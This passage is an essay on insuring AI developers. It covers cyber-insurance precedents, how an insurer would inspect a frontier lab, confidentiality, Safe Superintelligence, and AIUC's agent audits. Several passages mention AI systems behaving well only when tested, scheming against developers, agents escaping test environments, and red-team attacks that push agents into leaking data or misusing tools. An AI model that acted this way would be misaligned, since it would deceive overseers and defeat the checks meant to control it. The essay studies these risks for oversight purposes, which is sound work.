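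The victims also learn less, because lawyers often tell investigators to leave out recommendations. A company that received nine recommendations and followed three would look negligent if hackers later exploited a weakness covered by one of the other six. Much of this caution is probably unnecessary, since most breaches never lead to a lawsuit.

Some organisations do get forensic reports. Under the payment card industry's rules, a company that loses card data has to let a certified investigator examine the breach and share the findings with the industry's standards council. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the forensic report, and the company handed it over. Another insurer discussed incidents with customers only after paying their claims, so that they wouldn't fear losing the payout. Customers often withheld information anyway, with good reason, because the insurer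 sometimes declined to renew their policies after these discussions.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose two changes to the law. Work done in response to a breach would stay confidential whether or not a lawyer supervised it, so investigators could write freely. Companies would also have to disclose specific evidence about how the breach happened, so they couldn't use secrecy to escape responsibility.

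An AI developer investigating an accident would face the same temptation not to write down its findings. An insurer that was also paying for the developer's legal defence might prefer this too. No-fault liability would give both of them less reason to hide the findings. Trout favours it, and nuclear operators in effect face it after a severe accident. Trout also wants transparency rules, and thinks that laws requiring companies to announce breaches have made insurers and their customers work harder to prevent harm.

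### Have cyber insurers priced the risk well?

Trout thinks the pessimists underrate cyber insurers. His main evidence is the loss ratio, the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it earns. Insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%, which leaves room for expenses, bad years and profit. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wrecked computer systems around the world and caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than in the years before. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused insured losses of between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports found no large rise in premiums afterwards.

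These figures show that cyber insurance has been profitable, which doesn't mean that insurers priced it accurately. By Trout's own standard, a loss ratio below 40% suggests that insurers are charging too much. The cyber loss ratio also leaves out a lot of what NotPetya cost insurers, because many victims claimed on other kinds of policy. The drug company Merck, for example, sought about $1.4 billion from its property insurers.

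Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, when employees worked from home on poorly protected computers and criminals took advantage of people's fear, and notes that loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019, before the pandemic began, though the pandemic must have made things worse. One underwriter told Schwarcz and colleagues that after heavy ransomware losses in 2020, the insurer rebuilt its approach from the underwriter's own understanding rather than from real data. *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, argues that cyber insurers have consistently set the wrong prices and often drained their reserves as they learned.

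Insurers have also kept their losses down by refusing to cover some of the worst ones, as Trout acknowledges. A single flaw in Windows or in Amazon's cloud could hit thousands of policyholders at once, so many cyber insurers exclude attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure, and limit how much cover they sell. Whether such an exclusion holds up depends heavily on its wording. The US government blamed Russia for NotPetya, and Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

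An exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to prevent the loss. A cyber insurer that won't pay for attacks by foreign states gains nothing by helping a customer resist them. This would matter for frontier AI developers, whose models foreign governments may well want to steal.

### Right about the market, wrong about the company

Even a perfect loss ratio wouldn't show that insurers can tell a secure company from an insecure one. Suppose an insurer charges 100 companies $100,000 a year each. Half of them are careful and cost it an average of $20,000 each in annual claims. The other half are careless and cost it an average of $80,000 each. The insurer collects $10 million and pays out $5 million, so its loss ratio is 50%, in the middle of the target range, even if it doesn't know which companies are careful.

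Now suppose one of the careless companies could become careful by spending $30,000 a year. This would save the insurer $60,000 a year in claims, but the company's premium would stay at $100,000. The company would make the change only if it expected to avoid at least $30,000 a year in losses that its insurance doesn't cover, such as damage to its reputation.

Trout accepts that accurate prices for the whole market are little evidence that any one company's price is accurate, but he argues that crude prices are still useful. If an insurer charges by size, a company that does more of a risky activity pays more, so the premium discourages the activity even if it doesn't reward care. An AI company that doubled its number of customers would presumably pay a higher premium, and might expand more slowly as a result.

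This only works if the insurer measures the right activity. If premiums were based on revenue, a developer that trains powerful models but sells nothing would pay almost nothing, however dangerous its models were. The insurer would need another measure, such as how much computing power the developer uses.

An insurer with 5,000 cyber customers can also misjudge most of them and still do well, because the companies it overcharges make up for those it undercharges. It couldn't count on its mistakes cancelling out if it insured six frontier developers instead.

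### Do the required controls reduce claims?

Trout's second reply is that an insurer can require a control without knowing how to price it. A fire insurer can insist on sprinklers without knowing exactly how much each one is worth, and cyber insurers have done much the same with MFA.

This probably changed how companies behaved. The Washington think tank CSIS says in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that underwriters' demands largely shaped corporate cybersecurity during decades when Congress passed only narrow laws on the subject. But CSIS also thinks the market matured without developing a good way to verify what companies told their insurers. Insurers may therefore have spread MFA widely without knowing which customers had turned it on.

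It is harder to say whether these requirements reduced claims, and Trout's reply to Schwarcz and Wolff gives no claims data on this. Loss ratios fell after 2021, but higher premiums alone can lower a loss ratio. If claims stay at $60 million while premiums rise from $60 million to $120 million, the ratio falls from 100% to 50% without any improvement in customers' security.

If premiums have also come back down, as Trout reports, then claims probably did fall. The new requirements may have caused some of the fall. But if the pandemic caused the rise in claims, as Trout believes, then its end could explain most of the fall, and MFA would have contributed less.

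A better test would compare companies that adopted MFA because their insurer insisted with similar companies whose insurers hadn't yet required it. It would need to confirm that MFA was working on every important account, and to record after each breach whether the hackers had defeated it or got in another way. MFA very likely helps, since it makes a stolen password much less useful, but an insurer needs to know how much it helps compared with other security measures the customer could buy. Finan reports that underwriters at the department's workshops were already asking whether companies that followed the government's main cybersecurity framework, released in 2014, had fewer losses. To answer questions like that, they need the forensic details that lawyers often keep out of written reports.

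### Will AI insurers do any better?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to struggle even more. Companies can hide many AI failures, and a victim of hacking may never find out that the hacker used AI. Experts don't agree on which safeguards work, beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Few insurers employ people who could examine an advanced AI system, and brokers will press insurers to keep their questions short. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide and may happen often enough for insurers to compile statistics on them.

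Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report AI incidents and test their systems. In cybersecurity, Congress waited until 2022, a decade after the Arlington workshop, to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks. They think insurers would know much more today if Congress had done so 20 years earlier. They welcomed California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large AI developers report on their risks and safeguards.

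Trout agrees that AI changes too fast for insurers to rely on past losses. But he thinks AI is easier to test than nuclear power was, because an insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to see what goes wrong, and nobody would do that to a reactor. He also expects fewer intelligent adversaries than in cybersecurity, at least if the AI systems aren't scheming against their developers. That is a large exception, because an AI system that behaved well only during tests would get past an inspector much as a hacker gets past outdated defences.

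The comparison with cyber insurance is most convincing for ordinary businesses that use AI, because they will buy small policies in large numbers. Each frontier developer, by contrast, would need a policy large enough to pay for a thorough inspection. The insurer would still have to work out which safeguards to look for, and would still have a financial reason to avoid putting the worst findings in writing.

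## What would an insurer see inside an AI laboratory, and who else would learn of it?

Suppose a frontier developer applies for $500 million of liability cover for one year. The insurer would follow the usual steps of commercial underwriting, from the application form to the penalty for false statements on it, but applying them inside an AI laboratory is mostly still a proposal. Insurers have had little practice even with ordinary businesses that use AI. According to CSIS, they can't see which models their customers run, how customers govern those models, or whether the controls customers describe exist.

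### The inspection, step by step

The developer first fills in an application, where it must disclose material facts, meaning those that would affect whether the insurer takes the risk or what it charges. How much it must volunteer depends on the law. English law requires a business to give a fair picture of its risk, including things the insurer didn't ask about. American law mostly requires truthful answers to the questions on the form, so an American insurer has to know what to ask. If it asks only about released models, it may not learn about a stronger one that the developer's own engineers use every day.

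Some insurers have started asking. The insurer Beazley puts structured questions about AI governance to its customers as a condition of cover. Flo and Rudolf, two founders who spent a month planning an AI insurance company and then dropped the idea, drew up a checklist for companies that use AI to do legal work. They wanted to know:

- whether the company had run reasonable evaluations;
- whether the AI could reach one client's files while working for another;
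- whether people could step in;
- how easily someone could hijack the AI with a malicious instruction hidden in a document;
- whether a new version of the underlying model would go straight into use without checks.

Most of this also applies to a frontier developer. But the developer makes the new version itself, so the insurer would have to ask what the developer checks before its own staff start using it.

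The developer would want a confidentiality agreement before showing inspectors anything. These agreements are routine in business, though a frontier developer would probably need an unusually strict one. The inspectors might work in the developer's offices, on its machines, and take away only their conclusions. They wouldn't need a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model.

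An insurer can often judge a risk without learning its customer's trade secrets. A bakery's fire insurer needs to see the ovens and the wiring, not the recipes. Much of an AI developer's security can be checked in the same way. For example, an inspector can check who has access to a model's weights without knowing how the developer trained them. This doesn't work when the secret is also the safety measure. If a developer thinks its model is safe because of a new training method, the inspector has to understand the method or take the developer's word that it works.

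Security is the most conventional part of the review. The inspectors would ask who can copy the weights, and then hire people to try to steal them. They would also check the developer's evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, by comparing the developer's summary with the raw results and rerunning a sample. If 5% of the reported results were wrong, rerunning 20 at random would catch at least one error 64% of the time, and rerunning 60 would catch at least one 95% of the time. Any inspection is weaker if the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test.

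Inspectors should be more suspicious of the incident log. If a company runs thousands of experiments and its log is empty, probably nobody is recording incidents. Inspectors could interview engineers separately, ask each about the worst thing that went wrong that year, and check whether it is in the log. They should also ask what the lawyers kept out, since lawyers have kept material out of forensic reports in cyber insurance.

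According to Trout, underwriters already try to understand a client's psychology and culture before they accept the client. At an AI developer, they might ask who can stop a training run, whether anyone has, and what happened to that person afterwards.

After the review, the insurer sets its conditions. In their Cato Institute article, Ben-Shahar and Logue describe how insurers look for cheap safety measures, require them, and win customers by cutting the premium by more than the measures cost. Suppose it costs the developer $500,000 a year to have two people approve any copying of the weights, and this reduces the insurer's expected claims by $2 million. The insurer can cut the premium by $1 million, and both are better off. Insurers have long set conditions this way, but with AI nobody has the claims records to show that the measure is worth $2 million.

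A single inspection would soon be out of date. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes annual policies that cover the developer as a whole, including ordinary model updates. The insurer would have to underwrite the developer again after a big change, such as a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights, or capabilities beyond those the insurer evaluated. Commercial insurers already do this when a customer's business changes. A developer knows in advance when it will start a training run or publish weights, but it may not know that a model has gained a dangerous ability until somebody tests for it, so the insurer would also have to require those tests.

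Liability insurers normally want prompt notice of claims, and often of events that might lead to one. A frontier developer's insurer would also want to hear about near misses, such as an AI agent that got out of its test environment but did no damage. If each report raised the premium, the developer would have a reason to keep quiet, as cyber insurers' customers did when some of them lost their renewals for being frank. The insurer could promise not to charge more for near misses reported within, say, three days, and treat concealing one as a breach of the policy.

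If the developer lied on its application, the insurer could try to void the policy, as Travelers did with ICS. The law on this is established, but voiding the policy could leave victims unpaid. Compulsory car insurance often avoids this by making the insurer pay the victim first, then letting it recover the money from the driver. A policy for an AI developer could work the same way, although the insurer would charge for the risk that the developer could not repay it.

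### Who else would find out

The confidentiality agreement binds the developer and the insurer, but a $500 million policy usually involves several other companies. A broker normally sends the application to several insurers for quotes, so four or five might read it before any agrees to anything. Flo and Rudolf quote an estimate that one broker can maintain about a hundred client relationships. A broker who specialised in AI companies would probably have rival developers as clients. The developer could give all the bidders a short summary and let only the winner inspect, but then the quotes would depend on the summary.

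Reinsurers often rely on the insurer's underwriting, but a $500 million AI policy is so large and unusual that they would probably want to judge it individually. This matters even more if the insurer is a start-up, because many start-ups are managing general agents, which price and sell policies but rely on a reinsurer's money to pay the claims. Flo and Rudolf found that a new agent normally needs 6 to 24 months to find a reinsurer, and they stopped before finding one. A reinsurer that bears the whole loss will want to see the evidence for itself. A secretive developer would prefer something like the nuclear pool, where one team inspects on behalf of every member.

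The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who see the file. If 40 people see it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, there is a 33% chance that at least one does. With eight people, the chance is about 8%.

Inspectors are a particular worry because someone who inspects one laboratory may take a job at its competitor within months. Few people could judge a frontier developer's safety work, and many of them have probably worked for such a developer or would like to. The developer could ask the insurer to bar its inspectors from working for rivals for a year or two, but that would further shrink the small pool of experts.

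Insurance regulators would mostly see the insurer's standard wording and prices. Weil notes that insurers already file these with state regulators, though some specialist insurers of unusual risks are exempt. The filings can attract attention. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, according to CSIS. A filing could also reveal a customer without naming it. If an insurer filed a form for companies that train models above a certain size, and only six companies do, competitors could probably guess who had bought the policy. An unusual condition in the form might then hint at what the inspectors had found.

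Lawsuits can reveal much more. A defendant in a US federal lawsuit generally has to show the plaintiff any insurance policy that might pay the judgment, and the plaintiff can ask for the inspection reports too. Judges sometimes let only the lawyers read sensitive documents, but a developer can't know beforehand that a judge will agree.

A lawsuit between two companies can reveal secrets that damage both. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging facts began to emerge about how the owner had run the plant and how the manufacturer had checked its work. Trout reports that the two companies abruptly settled out of court under pressure from other plant owners. An insurer that sues to void a policy creates the same risk. When Travelers sued ICS, anyone following the case could read its allegations about ICS's defences against hackers. Private arbitration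 would keep disputes between insurer and developer out of court, but it wouldn't bind victims who sued the developer.

An insurer that also covers a developer's rivals could leak information by doing its job well. Suppose its inspectors see a cheap monitoring system at one laboratory that reliably catches agents leaving their test environment. They find nothing like it at a second laboratory, so they require a similar system as a condition of cover. The second developer has now learned something about how the first one works. Supporters of insurance count this as a benefit because it spreads good practice. Developers may not mind when the method is purely about safety, but they would mind very much if it also made agents more useful.

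Trout's preferred insurer is a mutual that all the frontier developers would own, which makes confidentiality harder to protect because rivals could sit on its board. He points out that no single developer would control the board, but the mutual would still need rules to keep one member's inspection files from directors employed by another. The directors might need only a rating and a price for each member, but if one company's price doubled after it gave notice of a training run, its competitors would infer that the insurer considered the run risky.

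### When the inspector is careless

An insurer that inspects carelessly may owe damages to people who never bought a policy from it. Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, someone who takes on a service that others need for their protection may be liable to them for performing it carelessly. American courts disagree about when this rule applies to insurers, according to a 2013 article in Self Funding Magazine about claims by employees.

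The outcome of Smith v. Allendale, a 1981 Michigan case, depended on whether the insurer had undertaken to provide a service to somebody else. An insurer that inspects only to set its premiums would have a good defence under that approach. A Georgia court had been less favourable to insurers a year earlier in Huggins v. Aetna, where it was enough that the employer or the employee had relied on the inspection. In Nelson v. Union Wire Rope, an Illinois court applying Florida law found that an inspection could fall under the rule even if the insurer also benefited from it.

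Suppose an insurer's inspector tells a developer that its test environment is secure. The developer cancels its own review, an AI agent escapes and damages a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues both companies. The developer's policy would pay up to its limit, but that limit wouldn't cap the claim against the insurer, which is for the insurer's own carelessness. How a court would decide that claim is hard to say, since a hospital with no connection to the developer is in a different position from an injured employee.

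The risk of such a lawsuit gives the insurer a reason to inspect carefully, but also a reason not to inspect at all, or to write that its visit was "for underwriting purposes only" and withhold its best advice. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, asks what role, if any, tort law should play in getting insurers to reduce their customers' risks. For AI, a reasonable compromise might be to hold the insurer liable for reckless or dishonest inspections but not for honest mistakes, because an insurer that could owe billions for one such mistake would probably decline to inspect.

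### What outsiders could infer from the policy

The developer might tell the public only that it has insurance. Flo and Rudolf list this among the benefits of cover, since a company can argue that it must be trustworthy if an insurer accepted it. Being insured is some evidence of trustworthiness, because at least one insurer assessed the developer and was willing to take the risk at some price. But a developer would announce only the insurer that accepted it, so the public would not learn of any that refused.

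Suppose it also publishes the limit, $500 million, and the price, 8% of the limit, or $40 million a year. If half of premiums go to claims, the insurer expects to pay out $20 million a year. If every claim would use up the whole limit, that implies a 4% chance of a full payout each year, or about one every 25 years.

An outsider has to guess how much of the premium the insurer expects to pay in claims. Half is a sensible guess for a familiar kind of insurance. An insurer that is unsure of its own estimate charges extra, so it expects to pay out a smaller share.

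| Share of the $40 million that the insurer expects to pay in claims | Expected claims per year | Implied yearly chance of a full payout |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $28 million | 5.6% |
| 50% | $20 million | 4% |
| 20% | $8 million | 1.6% |

A confident insurer that thinks the chance is 5.6% and a nervous one that thinks it is 1.6% could therefore quote the same price. Smaller payouts could also produce the same expected claims. A 20% chance of a $100 million claim each year costs the insurer $20 million a year on average, but would fit a developer with frequent medium-sized accidents.

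Exclusions make the price an even less reliable measure of risk. If the policy doesn't cover theft of the model by foreign governments, the price leaves out that risk, and a developer with terrible security against spies could pay the same as a well-guarded one. The price also depends on what the insurer expects to happen in court. If the insurer thinks victims would win only half the time, a 4% chance of a payout implies an 8% chance of a disaster.

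The lower a policy's limit, the less its premium reflects the risk of extreme harm. Suppose two developers each have a policy that pays up to $500 million. The first has a 4% chance of causing $500 million of harm in a year. The second has a 3% chance of causing $500 million of harm and a 1% chance of causing $500 billion. Each has a 4% chance of costing its insurer $500 million, so both should pay the same premium, even though the expected harm is $20 million a year from the first and about $5 billion a year from the second.

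Outsiders would learn more by comparing prices. If an insurer charged one developer $40 million and another $20 million for the same limit under the same wording, most of the unknown loading would cancel out. The insurer would probably think the first developer about twice as costly to insure. A sudden rise in one developer's price at renewal would also be informative, unless every developer's price rose that year. Outsiders would need the full policy wording to make these comparisons, and developers may be reluctant to publish it.

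The developer's choice of insurer also skews the price downwards. If five insurers estimate its expected claims at $12 million, $18 million, $20 million, $24 million and $36 million, it will probably buy from the one that estimated $12 million. The public then sees the most optimistic of the five estimates. That insurer may know something the others don't, or it may just have made the biggest mistake.

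### An insurer or an auditor the developer pays

A developer could also hire an auditor to inspect it and publish a verdict. Several American laws and bills build on this idea through independent verification organisations, private bodies that governments license and developers pay. A 2026 Connecticut law sets up a pilot with up to five of them. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one.

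Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Bond issuers chose and paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies were under pressure to be lenient. A government could revoke the licences of verifiers that passed every developer, but it would need experts who could tell whether an assessment was lenient or correct, and a government with enough of those experts would have less need for private verifiers.

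Developers would also shop for a lenient insurer. Weil answers that such an insurer would charge too little and then have to pay the claims, while one that charged too much would lose the customer. An overly lenient auditor keeps its fee. It may suffer later if its reputation collapses, but Weil expects the prospect of repeat business to influence the auditor more.

An insurer can underestimate the risk of a rare disaster for years before it pays a claim. Suppose it prices the $500 million policy as though the yearly chance of a full payout were 1%, when it is 4%. It has underestimated its expected claims by $15 million a year, yet it has an 82% chance of going five years without a claim. By then the managers who sold the policy may have collected their bonuses and moved on. A car insurer that made the same mistake would probably notice within a year or two, because car crashes are common.

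Critics also reply that an insurer can't lose more than the policy limit. Weil largely accepts this, and writes that for extreme and very unlikely catastrophes, insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. That seems too strong for an insurer that could pay its limit in full, since a $500 million loss is far more than an auditor would face. Weil would be right if the disaster bankrupted the insurer or stopped the courts from working.

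For these extreme risks, he would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. Disclosure would help outsiders a lot, since a written assessment could cover the catastrophes that the price leaves out. But it would also remove much of an insurer's appeal to a secretive developer. Sending the assessments only to a regulator might keep most of the benefit, if the regulator could keep them private.

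An auditor has some advantages over an insurer. It can examine whatever the law or its client requires, including dangers that insurers won't cover and so have no financial reason to study. It also doesn't pay for the developer's legal defence, so it has less reason to want awkward findings left unwritten.

Weil suggests that the insurer could hire the auditor. This seems better than either working alone, because the auditor would answer to a company that loses money if the audit is wrong. Underwriters Laboratories worked for fire insurers in its early decades. Manufacturers pay it now, and Weil thinks the arrangement still works because people who buy a product such as a toaster want an honest test, since they are the ones it might injure. The victims of an AI disaster may never have bought anything from the developer, so they can't put the same pressure on it.

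### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) would be among the hardest developers to insure, and it is among those that outsiders know least about. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI describes itself as having "one goal and one product", and says it will advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 SSI had no revenue, no plans to sell anything soon and a valuation of $32 billion.

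According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), SSI had raised about $8 billion and employed roughly 50 people by that autumn, but had still published no model, product or paper. In August, one of its investors, Gavin Baker, had said that a launch was imminent, as Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, but none followed. FutureSearch estimates a 42% chance that SSI will show the public nothing by the end of 2028.

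Many companies buy liability insurance because somebody else requires it. CSIS says that business customers routinely refuse suppliers who can't prove they are insured, and Flo and Rudolf met at least one AI company that needed a policy mainly to satisfy a contract. SSI has no customers to require insurance. Its investors could require it, but they can lose only what they put in, so they have little reason to want the company to spend money on compensating strangers. Globes reports that some investors are thought to be pressing for progress towards a product, which would bring customers who might ask for proof of insurance. Nvidia, which is supplying SSI's next computers, could also make insurance a condition of the deal, though there is no sign that it has.

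SSI could easily afford a policy, since a premium of $40 million would be 0.5% of the money it has raised. But it could also pay for a moderately large accident from its own funds, and it knows far more about its research than any insurer does. Flo and Rudolf ruled out frontier developers as customers for both of these reasons.

An insurer would struggle to find a basis for pricing SSI's policy. It couldn't use revenue, because SSI has none. Weil suggests using training compute, evaluations and the extent of deployment, but SSI hasn't deployed anything, and outsiders know nothing about its evaluations. An insurer that hadn't yet been inside SSI would therefore have little but compute to go on. SSI says its compute will grow tenfold within a year, so a premium proportional to compute would rise from $4 million to $40 million. That would probably be too crude, for two reasons. Ten times the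 compute doesn't necessarily mean ten times the danger, and SSI says it is following a new research direction, so other companies' models may be a poor guide to what it can do with its compute.

Most of SSI's risk for now arises before any release. A thief could steal its weights, or an agent could escape during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weil notes that the gravest scenarios would involve the same failures, weakened safeguards and breached containment. If SSI had a similar accident, a policy that covered only harm from products would pay nothing. The insurer would have to cover research too, and send inspectors before a big training run as well as before a launch.

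Insurers would also have to see some of the research. SSI says it approaches safety and capabilities "in tandem", so what makes its systems safe may be inseparable from what it most wants to hide. An inspector who looked only at locks and access records would learn whether someone could steal the model, but not whether the model was safe. SSI's small size would help, since an inspector could interview all 50 employees for two hours each in about 100 hours.

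SSI's joint announcement with NVIDIA (2026) says that Nvidia invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. Nvidia put $5 billion at risk, according to FutureSearch. It also supplies OpenAI, so SSI was willing to show its research to a company that does business with a rival.

The precedent applies only partly to insurers. An investor wants to know whether the research will succeed, and may accept a small chance of disaster in return for an enormous profit. An insurer gets the same premium however well the research goes, so it would look for what could go wrong. Nvidia also had money and scarce computers to offer in exchange for access, whereas an insurer would offer to pay up to $500 million for harm to other people. SSI may not think that is worth granting access for.

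## What do AI insurers test and cover today?

Most of the insurance that would pay for an AI accident today is in policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. If a shop's chatbot gives a customer seriously harmful advice, the shop might claim on its general liability, professional liability or cyber policy, and each insurer might argue that another should pay.

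In July 2026, AIUC published *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report whose co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. It estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). AIUC sells the specialist cover that would replace silent cover, and some people in the industry think its warnings are overstated.

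In 2024 criminals impersonated executives of the engineering firm Arup on deepfake video calls, and an employee in Hong Kong sent them about $25 million. Rosanes notes that a claim like this could fall under crime, cyber or social-engineering cover, and that the parties would probably argue over whether the employee had made the transfer voluntarily.

Silent cover also gives insurers no reason to inspect anything, because they haven't charged for the risk and so can't offer a discount for reducing it. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

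### Exclusions since 2025

Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office, owned by the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Since January 2026 it has offered an optional exclusion for commercial general liability, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. An insurer that adopts the wording can refuse claims for bodily injury, property damage or advertising injury (such as defamation in an advert) that arise from generative AI. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

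The insurer W. R. Berkley went much further in one proposed exclusion, which would remove coverage for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including any product that incorporates it. Read literally, the exclusion might let the insurer refuse to defend a roofer against a customer's lawsuit over a leak because the lawsuit mentioned the roofer's AI scheduling app.

CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. An insurer that files for an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. But Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* warns that an insurer with an approved but unused exclusion can add it at the next renewal, perhaps leaving the customer little time to find other cover.

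Some insurers still cover AI claims but cap them well below the policy's overall limit. Others make customers disclose how they use and govern AI, so a customer with poor governance may get no payment. *When AI goes off-script*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, suggests questions for insurers to ask, such as what stops an AI agent from reaching systems outside its job, and how the company finds employees who use AI tools without permission. These questions are sensible, but customers can answer them wrongly. International Control Services gave its insurer, Travelers, a wrong answer about multi-factor authentication, and Travelers found out only after an attack.

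### AIUC and its backers

AIUC is the best case to examine because it tests its customers' AI itself. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding. Former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman led the round through his fund NFDG, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also invested. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Friedman joined Meta's superintelligence laboratory soon after investing.

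The founders have similar ties. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, was Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire. He also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025). Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, a research group that tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, previously founded a consumer underwriting business.

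These people probably know better than most insurers what to look for inside an AI lab. But a frontier developer competing with Anthropic might hesitate to show its secrets to a company that has taken money from one of Anthropic's founders.

Mark Neely, a consultant, wrote in *AIUC $40m* (September 2026) that AIUC had raised $40 million, citing a podcast interview with Kvist. Neely names no investors and doesn't say whether the figure includes the original $15 million.

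### What the AIUC-1 audit tests

AIUC-1 is the company's standard for AI agents. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* describes 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory and half dependent on what the agent does. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, an AI voice company that holds the certificate, so he writes as a customer.

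Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. It starts with an assessment of what the agent can do and which safeguards it lacks. The company then fixes the gaps, and AIUC attacks the working system, trying to make it leak data, invent facts, follow hidden instructions or misuse its tools. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate, which lasts a year. Every quarter, AIUC repeats the technical tests and can update the standard.

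AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, gives the example of an agent that can issue refunds. The company has to show that the agent can use only approved payment tools, within set limits, and that every use is recorded. The company may also have a person approve sensitive refunds. A tester then tries to get the agent to make an unauthorised refund, open restricted data or take decisions outside its job.

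AIUC prefers records of an agent's actions to records of its written reasoning, partly because the reasoning may not show how the agent reached its decision. It also notes that storing the reasoning could expose proprietary information. The preference may appeal to a secretive developer, since records of actions probably reveal less.

ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Limebear doesn't say how many they passed. If AIUC spread the tests evenly, each category had about 417. Even if an agent passed all 417 in a category, the tests could only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 0.7% on similar attempts. At that rate, an agent facing 10,000 such attempts a year might fail 70 times. That could be tolerable for unauthorised $50 refunds but not for anything that could kill people.

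The audit also takes fairly little work for companies that build on a certified platform. ElevenLabs' customers start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. However, a flaw in a shared platform could affect many certified companies at once.

### How the results affect the insurance

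Kvist says an AI system that passes the audit could get better insurance terms, much as car insurers give discounts for airbags. Goldman gives no figures, so the size of any saving is unclear. For now, the stronger incentive may be that certification makes the insurance available at all. ElevenLabs (2026) announced in February that it was the first company to have an active policy backed by AIUC-1, covering its voice agents. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something incorrect.

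AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* quotes AIUC's claim that "the world's most trusted insurers" back the policies, but doesn't name the insurers. AIUC appears to be a managing general agent that relies on those insurers to pay claims, since its reported $40 million wouldn't cover one full payout.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks and sells the policy, but other companies pay for its mistakes. This weakens the argument that an insurer inspects carefully because it loses money if it is wrong. Those companies could stop backing AIUC after a run of bad claims, which would seriously threaten a start-up, but that might take many years if losses are rare. The arrangement would be more reassuring if AIUC published how much of each loss it bears.

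### Other insurers

| Insurer | What it examines | What triggers payment | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | An agent's controls and its response to attacks | Harm from an agent, such as wrong information or leaked data | $50 million |
| Armilla | Known AI security threats, at least when pricing its product warranty | A model's errors or poor performance, or a breach of regulations | $25 million |
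| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | A legal claim made while the policy is in force | None given by CSIS |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model's accuracy or error rate | Performance below an agreed level | None given by CSIS |

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold aiSure since 2018. Its approach to payment is the most distinctive because the policy pays when an AI tool misses a guaranteed level of performance, without anyone having to sue or prove carelessness. Suppose a software company guarantees lenders that its mortgage-screening tool will be right 97% of the time. If accuracy falls to 94%, the company owes the lenders compensation, and Munich Re covers it. Munich Re does insure a mortgage-screening tool, which it evaluated itself, but these percentages are invented.

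This arrangement solves several problems that cyber insurers had. Performance can be measured before the sale and every month afterwards, and lawyers have no investigators' report to suppress. But it works because mistakes happen often enough to be counted. If a model is right 97% of the time, its errors could all be trivial, or they could include an occasional disastrous one.

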